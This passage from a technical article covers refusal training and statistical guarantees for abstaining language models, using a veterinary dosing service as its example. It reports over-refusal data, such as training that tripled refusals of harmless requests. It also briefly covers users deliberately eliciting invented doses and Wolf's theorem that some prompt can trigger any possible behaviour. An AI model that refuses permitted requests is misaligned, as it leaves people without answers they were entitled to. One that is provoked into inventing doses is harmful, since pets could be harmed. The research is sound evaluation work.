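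If all refusals depended on one shared direction, training that strengthened it would make the model refuse more often everywhere, including when it should answer. If each kind of refusal had its own direction, training on missing facts wouldn't help with ambiguity, but it wouldn't cause false refusals elsewhere either. Even with a shared direction for refusing, a model could have many separate ways of detecting a reason to refuse. That would explain why refusal spreads to new tests more easily than the ability to judge when to refuse.

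The evidence is limited because the researchers kept only sets on which every model behaved as intended, which excludes borderline requests. A question about a fictional person's phone number may also look like a privacy problem, which could make the two directions seem more alike. HypoTermInstruct's direction for invented terms was almost at right angles to its safety direction, but the results are compatible because the invented-term direction marks whether the model recognises a term, not whether it refuses.

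Son and colleagues did not include ambiguity in their comparison, but Itai and colleagues included it along with knowledge limits and safety. When they added a fixed vector to Qwen3-4B's activations, the model asked which bill the user meant. Steering a model towards abstaining in general can therefore sometimes produce a fitting clarifying question, though probably only if the model has already detected the ambiguity.

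### The order of training

Son and colleagues also trained each model on knowledge refusals, safety refusals or both, which tests the idea of a shared mechanism more directly. For knowledge refusals, they used CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues' filtering method. They used safety data to train the models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that resemble them. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. "Safe requests refused" means harmless requests worded like harmful ones that the model refused.

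| Training | TriviaQA: correct / wrong / refused | Safe requests refused | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% / 20% / 17% | 26% | 66% |
| Knowledge only | 52% / 9% / 40% | 60% | 42% |
| Safety only | 49% / 19% / 32% | 12% | 50% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57% / 12% / 30% | 15% | 67% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42% / 8% / 50% | 75% | 35% |
| Both mixed together | 38% / 14% / 48% | 16% | 52% |

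Training the model to admit ignorance about facts more than doubled its refusals of harmless requests, although the training had nothing to do with harm. The same training raised Qwen's refusal rate from 35% to 55% but lowered Gemma's from 83% to 69%. Conversely, safety training nearly doubled Llama's refusals of factual questions from TriviaQA, and almost all the new refusals replaced correct answers. Gemma's new refusals also replaced mostly correct answers, while Qwen's replaced mostly wrong ones.

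Llama refused 15% of the harmless requests when knowledge training came before safety training. In the reverse order, it refused 75% and did much worse at maths. A likely reason is that the safety data included many answers to harmless requests, so safety training could correct the excessive refusals caused by knowledge training, but only if it came second.

Putting the abstention training last protects it from later fine-tuning, but these results show that it can also make the model refuse too much. Developers who use this order should mix answers to harmless requests into the final stage and measure how often the model refuses such requests, even if the service will rarely receive a harmful one.

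### Refusing well and being reliable

A model can refuse more often and still be wrong on more than half of the questions it answers. After knowledge training alone, Llama refused 63% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It answered 18% correctly and 21% wrongly, so it was wrong on 53% of the questions it answered. That was down from 61% before training, but users still could not take an answer as a reliable sign that the model knew the facts.

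The same gap appears when a model is given the evidence. On QASPER, GRACE raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-4B recognised from 42% to 75%, but it didn't make the model better at using passages that contained the answer. When the researchers supplied the correct passages for every question, the trained model answered 76% correctly, compared with 84% for the untrained model with three examples in its prompt. Some of the loss may come from wrongly marking the evidence as insufficient, and some from misreading it.

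Refusal training can also affect performance on tasks it didn't cover. Llama's score on school maths fell from 65.5% to 42.3% after knowledge training, and Qwen's fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. The published results don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so the models may have declined many problems they could still solve. Gemma lost only two points in maths but six on MMLU.

General-knowledge tests can miss such losses. GRACE left Qwen3-4B's score on 11 MMLU subjects almost unchanged, at 66.1% or 67.6% depending on the training set, compared with 66.0% before. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the training preserved general ability. But Llama and Qwen gained about two points on MMLU from the same knowledge training that lowered their maths scores by more than 20. Refusal training may disturb the multi-step reasoning that maths problems need without affecting a model's ability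 to pick an option on a multiple-choice test.

A test of refusals alone would also have missed the fall in base models' safety scores after training on HypoTermInstruct's invented terms. A veterinary service that also summarises records, calculates bills or translates messages should test each of those tasks before and after training, because neither refusal rates nor a general benchmark will show whether the model can still do them.

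## What can be guaranteed, and by what means

After training and testing its model, the veterinary service has to tell clinics what they can rely on. It can guarantee that every dose comes with a quotation from the vet's note by using a program to block any reply without one. It could also say that the model invents a dose for fewer than 1% of incomplete messages. A large enough test can establish this with a stated probability for messages like those in the test. A report that the model refused more often after training only describes what happened in one experiment.

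| Strength of the promise | Techniques | What can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| By construction | Programs that check requests or replies, constrained decoding, fixed lists of outputs | A bug, or a reply that bypasses the check |
| With a stated probability | Testing a frozen system on a random sample, choosing a confidence threshold on fresh data | An unlucky sample, or future requests that differ from it |
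| Observed | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, prompts, refusal tokens, probes | Almost any change of conditions |

A trained behaviour can move from the bottom row to the middle one if the developer freezes the whole system, including its prompt and settings, and tests it on a random sample of requests. The test then gives a statistical bound, whatever the training method. Training can't move the behaviour to the top row, because training only shifts probabilities. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that even a refusal token doesn't guarantee a refusal.

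### Checks outside the model

If the model's reply must contain a dose and a quotation from the vet's note, a program can check each reply before the owner sees it and replace any that breaks this rule with a fixed message, such as "Please phone the clinic." The table lists four such checks. Each works only if the program is correct and every request or reply passes through it.

| Check | What it ensures | What can still go wrong |
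|---|---|---|
| Reject replies that don't fit the schema | Every accepted reply has the required fields, with the right type of content | The dose can be any number the schema allows |
| Reject answers whose quotation isn't in the source | The quoted words occur in the source | The quotation may not support the answer |
| Reject requests with an empty weight or unit | The model never receives a request with those fields empty | The owner may have typed the wrong weight |
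| Accept only replies from a fixed list | The user never reads text that the model made up | The model may choose the wrong reply |

A genuine quotation may be weak evidence that the answer is correct. If the vet's note reads "Bella, 10 kg. Prednisone 5 mg/kg, with food", a reply that gives 500 milligrams and quotes "Prednisone 5 mg/kg" passes the check, although the dose in the note works out to 50. A reply that quotes only "with" also passes, unless the program sets a minimum length. Here the program could multiply the two numbers itself, but most questions can't be answered by arithmetic.

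The required-field check is exact only when the owner fills in a form. If the owner writes a free message, something, usually another language model, has to find the weight in it. A program can confirm that "22" occurs in the message, but not that it is the dog's weight, because the owner may have written "She's 22 months old."

After the program rejects a reply, it can safely show the fixed message. If it instead asks the model to try again until a reply passes, a model without evidence may eventually attach an irrelevant sentence from the note, and the program would accept it.

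A model restricted to a fixed list of outputs can still choose the wrong one. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models that could only choose from numbered options. Given messages from bank customers and a list of 77 possible purposes, the 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly 55% of the time and the 0.6-billion one 18%. In another test, the researchers removed the correct option. After fine-tuning and with a confidence threshold, both models still chose one of the remaining, wrong options about 60% of the time.

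Giving the model an explicit "none of the above" option helps. On a different set of customer requests, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model chose from 15 purposes and "none of the above". Half the requests fitted none of the purposes, and the model was right 87% of the time.

### What a clean test proves

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

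(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A model that handles 300 ambiguous test requests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%, or about 1,000 failures in 100,000 such requests. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 requests without a failure, and one failure among them raises it to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes the 300 requests are a random sample of those the service will receive, so repeated replies to one request count only once. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

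### Choosing a confidence threshold

Many systems score how likely each answer is to be right. In selective prediction, the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those given, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions answered.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the threshold so that selective risk stays under a limit with a stated probability. They used an exact bound from the binomial distribution. If k of n answers were wrong, the upper bound b solves

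Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. In other words, b is the error rate at which a result this good or better would occur with probability δ. With k at zero, this is the rule for a clean test.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions above the threshold and gets 4 wrong. The observed selective risk is 0.8%, and the 95% upper bound is about 1.8%. The bound holds only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at those 500 answers. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors is partly selecting for luck.

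Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for testing several thresholds by dividing δ by the number tested. Their binary search through 1,000 labelled questions tests ten thresholds, so each gets a δ of 0.5% instead of 5%. With the same 4 errors in 500 answers, the bound rises to about 2.5%. The developer can avoid the correction by using one set of questions to choose the threshold and another to calculate the bound.

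The method was tested on image classifiers. One network, which misclassified about 6.5% of a set of small photographs, had to keep its error rate to at most 1% on the images it answered, with 99.9% confidence. It answered for 78.6% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The new images came from the same collection as the ones used to set up the method, so this was a fair test of the mathematics but didn't show what happens when the inputs change.

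### Why one confidence score may not be enough

A score that predicts wrong answers may fail to detect questions that have no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared a model's confidence in its answer, based on token probabilities, with a linear probe on its activations, in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The paper measured each signal's chance of ranking a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, so guessing would score 0.5.

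On the SelfAware questions, readouts of answer confidence scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and the probes between 0.97 and 0.99. The probes' lead partly reflects how the test questions were worded, because a classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.87. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some with false premises, the confidence readouts scored 0.50 to 0.58 and the probes 0.69 to 0.73. The models' confidence in their answers was about the same whether or not the question had a false premise.

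Wagner therefore set one threshold for each signal and calculated two bounds. The model could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones it would get wrong, with 90% confidence that both limits held. The test contained only 16 questions that Llama 3.1 8B would get right. Under these limits, it answered 12 of them (75%), compared with 5 (31%) when a single confidence threshold had to meet both limits.

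The second limit is also less strict than it may appear. Llama got 42% of the answerable questions right. If it answers three quarters of the questions it got right and half of the ones it got wrong, 48% of the answers it gives to these questions will be wrong. Wagner found that tighter limits on wrong answers could not pass with so few examples.

Setting separate limits shows which guarantees a service can offer without refusing too many sound questions. On CREPE, four of the five models met a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each model. A threshold passed in about half of the splits, and it then exceeded its limit on the test questions in at most 3.8% of cases, within the 5% that the method allows.

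### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, bound a different quantity, the share of all requests that the model answers wrongly. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of n questions with known answers.
2. For each question, take the model's answer at temperature zero and sample ten more. Have the model count how many of the ten agree with it.
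3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers k that the system would still give if it abstained whenever the agreement was below the threshold.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the chosen limit.

With 500 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most 24 wrong answers on the calibration set, because (24 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just under 5%. The 1 added to the numerator allows for the next, unseen request to be an error. The method requires no retraining and does not depend on the agreement score being good, since a poor score only leads to more abstentions.

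A 5% limit on wrong answers, counted over all requests, can allow a much higher error rate among the answers given. If the system answers 200 of 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong, it meets the limit, but a quarter of its answers are wrong. A clinic that reads "5% error" will probably expect only one in twenty of the answers it receives to be wrong.

The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from a particular set can let the rate exceed 5%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a bound for a particular set. For 500 questions and a 5% limit, it guarantees with 90% confidence only that the rate is below about 9.6%. They also describe stricter versions that keep the rate under the chosen limit with high probability, but these make the model abstain more often.

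Any mistakes in marking the answers add to the error rate. For one dataset with long answers, the researchers compared the automatic marking with their own on 100 answers and chose a setting at which the automatic marking made four mistakes. They calculated that the true error rate could then be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

Later methods mostly bound selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, which is closer to what users care about. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence bound on this rate at each threshold and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound stays under the limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two related methods. COIN also uses upper confidence bounds. LEC instead requires the expected number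 of wrong answers to be at most the limit times the expected number of answers, which makes it less conservative.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, give guarantees on both how often the model answers and how often it is right. They report that 75% of the model's answers were correct.

### When future requests differ

All these bounds assume that the calibration requests and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. A new group of users whose requests differ from the calibration set can break this assumption without anyone noticing.

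In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model that answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about was wrong on 9.8% of them in English and 35.4% in Arabic. The two sets of questions were not translations of each other, so the gap may be due to harder Arabic questions rather than the language. A clinic that gained Arabic-speaking clients would have to worry about both possibilities.

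A guarantee on the error rate can fail simply because the questions are harder. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on easy questions to keep errors under 10% gave a Qwen model an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate without abstention was above the target. Selective risk, the error rate on the questions the model answers, exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each labelled outcome did no better in these cases, although it worked well when the data changed gradually.

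A model's accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a guarantee calibrated on one dataset will hold on another. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated models to produce sets of labels for network traffic that would contain the right label 90% of the time. When the traffic came from another dataset, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B still ranked the right label first for 77% to 78% of inputs, but none of their sets contained it. Gemma's sets were all empty because its confidence no longer reached the threshold.

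If the requests change only slightly, the guarantee weakens only slightly. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that the share of requests answered wrongly rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of requests, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If 10% of requests come from a new group and the other 90% are unchanged, this distance is at most 0.1, so a 5% bound becomes 15%, even if the model answers every request from the new group wrongly. As in conformal abstention, the bound holds on average over calibration sets.

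For larger changes in the input, researchers can only measure the risk. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds to keep selective risk at or below 10%, using familiar tasks and two unfamiliar ones, then tested them on nine other kinds of changed input with three training runs each. With a learned score that combined several measures of uncertainty, Qwen3 0.6B exceeded 10% in 5 of the 27 tests and Qwen3 4B in 3. With the highest option probability as the score, they exceeded it in 15 and 5 tests, respectively. The learned score is evidently better, particularly for the smaller model, but Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes they didn't calibrate on. With these thresholds, the models also answered only 38% and 56% of the changed inputs, respectively.

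A learned selector that helps on one dataset can fail on another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3 14B's answers to release. On TriviaQA, compared with using the model's own calibrated confidence, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. When they applied it unchanged to Natural Questions, it scored lower than a program that always abstains.

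Using a test to predict the model's failure rate assumes that later requests will resemble the tested ones. This assumption fails when someone tries to mislead the model, because they choose requests for their effect. Suppose the model invents a dose for 1% of incomplete messages in the test, and a user finds one such message and posts it on a forum. If 500 of the next 10,000 incomplete messages are copies of it, and the model fails on each, the failure rate is about 6%. The 1% rate was correct for requests from people who weren't looking for failures.

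### Probes that decide when to stop

A probe can also stop a model partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the developer gives abstention a value between 0 and 1, where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If abstention is worth 0.3, the software stops the model as soon as its chance of ending with a correct answer falls below 30%.

The researchers prove that this rule never does worse on average than letting the model finish, because it abstains, which is worth 0.3, only when continuing is worth less than that. The proof assumes that the software knows the true chance of success after every token. In practice, the researchers trained a small network to estimate that chance from the model's activations, so the results below are observations that the proof does not guarantee.

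On a set of olympiad maths problems, Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, was right 16% of the time when it answered every problem. When it completed only the tenth of its answers selected by the probe, 64% of them were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. With the same limit, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91% using the probe, compared with 75% for the best alternative. More than a third of the answers Phi-3 completed with the probe were still wrong, so a weak model can remain unreliable even with a useful probe.

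Wagner used a probe to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to challenge a question's premise. When every prompt contained that instruction, the model challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound ones. When the probe selected which questions got the instruction, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones, so it missed more false premises but its challenges were much more often justified.

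A service can turn either result into a statistical guarantee by fixing the probe and threshold and counting errors on new requests. The assumption about future requests then also applies to the probe.

### Limits that better methods cannot remove

Kotte derives a minimum rate of abstention that no choice of score or threshold can avoid. Let μ be the model's error rate if it answers everything, α the highest acceptable selective risk, and c the coverage. The errors among the answers given are at most αc. The requests it abstains on can contain at most 1 − c errors, if it would have got every one of them wrong. So μ ≤ αc + 1 − c, which rearranges to

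abstention rate = 1 − c ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

On a task of finding names in news text, Qwen2.5 3B had an error rate of 42%. To limit errors to 10% of the inputs it answers, it would have to abstain on at least 35.6% of all inputs. The 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% and would have to abstain on at least 15.6%. Reaching these minimums requires a score that perfectly separates errors from correct answers, so real systems abstain more. A developer can calculate the minimum from just the model's error rate and the chosen limit, before building anything else.

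*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Training that makes invented doses rare but not impossible would then still let users deliberately elicit them.

A simplified example shows why a prompt's length could matter. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of a careful writer, with weight 0.999, and a speculating one, with weight 0.001. If each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely in the speculating writer's text as in the careful writer's, ten sentences multiply the odds of speculation by 1,024, and the model becomes about equally likely to continue as either writer. If each sentence is only 1.1 times as likely, ten sentences raise the probability of speculation to 0.26%,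 and even odds take about 73 sentences.

The theorem proves that such a prompt exists. It does not imply that a worried owner will write one by accident, or that an attacker can find one quickly. It also assumes that the prompt can be chosen freely, and it covers only the model's output. A program that limits messages to a few sentences restricts the choice of prompt, and a program that blocks any dose without a quoted weight still works when the model has been provoked.

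### Whether a narrow domain is enough

The usual reply to these limits is that a small model built for one task doesn't have to be reliable on every possible prompt. If a filter admits only dosing questions, for example, the developer can sample them thoroughly and get a useful bound on the model's failure rate.

Kotte's results partly support this. Five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters averaged a 3.3% error rate when extracting data into a fixed format, so they could meet a 10% limit without abstaining. On open questions from Natural Questions, their average error rate was 80.4%, so they would have to abstain on at least 78.2% of the questions to meet the same limit.

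But a narrow domain doesn't guarantee a low error rate. The same five models had an average error rate of 35.6% on finding names in news text, which is a narrow task. Sorting bank customers' messages is narrow too. On that task and on a set of financial tweets, 30% to 60% of Qwen3 0.6B's decisions were wrong even among the most confident 5%. The 3.3% is also roughly a rate per field, so if errors were independent, nearly three in ten records with ten fields would contain at least one.

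The filter will also make mistakes. If 2% of the messages that pass it are of a kind missing from the calibration set, the total variation bound limits the resulting increase in the share of messages answered wrongly to two percentage points. That increase is manageable, and the developer can estimate it by labelling a sample of the messages that pass.

The case for a guarantee is strongest when the developer can list every possible input. A form with three drugs, two units and 200 possible weights has 1,200 combinations, and the developer could test them all. But an ordinary program could calculate those doses too. In the dosing service, the model would be more useful for reading the owner's message and filling in the form. The owner then confirms the weight, such as "22 pounds", and the program calculates the dose. The model can still misread the message, but a wrong weight reaches the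 calculation only if the owner confirms it.

### What to state at deployment

Suppose the service lets owners write freely and has no confirmation step. A careful statement to clinics might read:

1. Owners can ask in English about prednisone doses for dogs. We have not tested other drugs, animals or languages.
2. A program calculates each dose from a weight quoted from the owner's message and a rate quoted from the vet's note. It blocks any dose that lacks either quotation.
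3. We tested a random sample of 830 messages from August 2026. Of these, 300 were ambiguous or incomplete, and the service gave no dose for any of them. The true failure rate could be as high as 1%.
4. The service gave 500 doses, and 4 were wrong. The true rate could be as high as 1.8%. It declined 30 of the 530 clear messages, or 5.7%, and the true rate could be as high as 7.6%.
5. These rates apply to the model file, prompt, temperature and software version listed below, and to owners who write in good faith.
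6. Each month, a vet checks 100 random replies to ambiguous or incomplete messages. If four or more contain a dose, or if any of the listed conditions changes, we suspend automatic doses and repeat the test.

Each bound in the example has 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. For 95% confidence in all three together, the service would need to calculate each at about 98.3% confidence, which raises the bound for incomplete messages from 1% to about 1.4%.

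The trigger of four failures is a compromise between raising false alarms and missing a real deterioration. If the true failure rate is 1%, a sample of 100 will contain four or more failures only about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the vet will find at least four about 74% of the time, so a serious deterioration could still go unnoticed for a month or two.

The service can also watch for changes without labelling anything, by comparing the current mix of answers, questions and refusals with the mix during the test. Saeed and colleagues applied such a test to windows of 50 decisions and detected 95% to 99% of changes in the frequency of the correct options. Detectors based on confidence or input content missed these changes. A change in the mix is a good reason to label a new sample early, though it doesn't prove that errors have increased.

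The list of conditions should include more than the model. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) warns that a change in the prompts, the score, the verifier or the labelling policy can also invalidate a calibration. If the vets start accepting estimated weights where they used to require exact ones, the service will need new rates even though its model hasn't changed.
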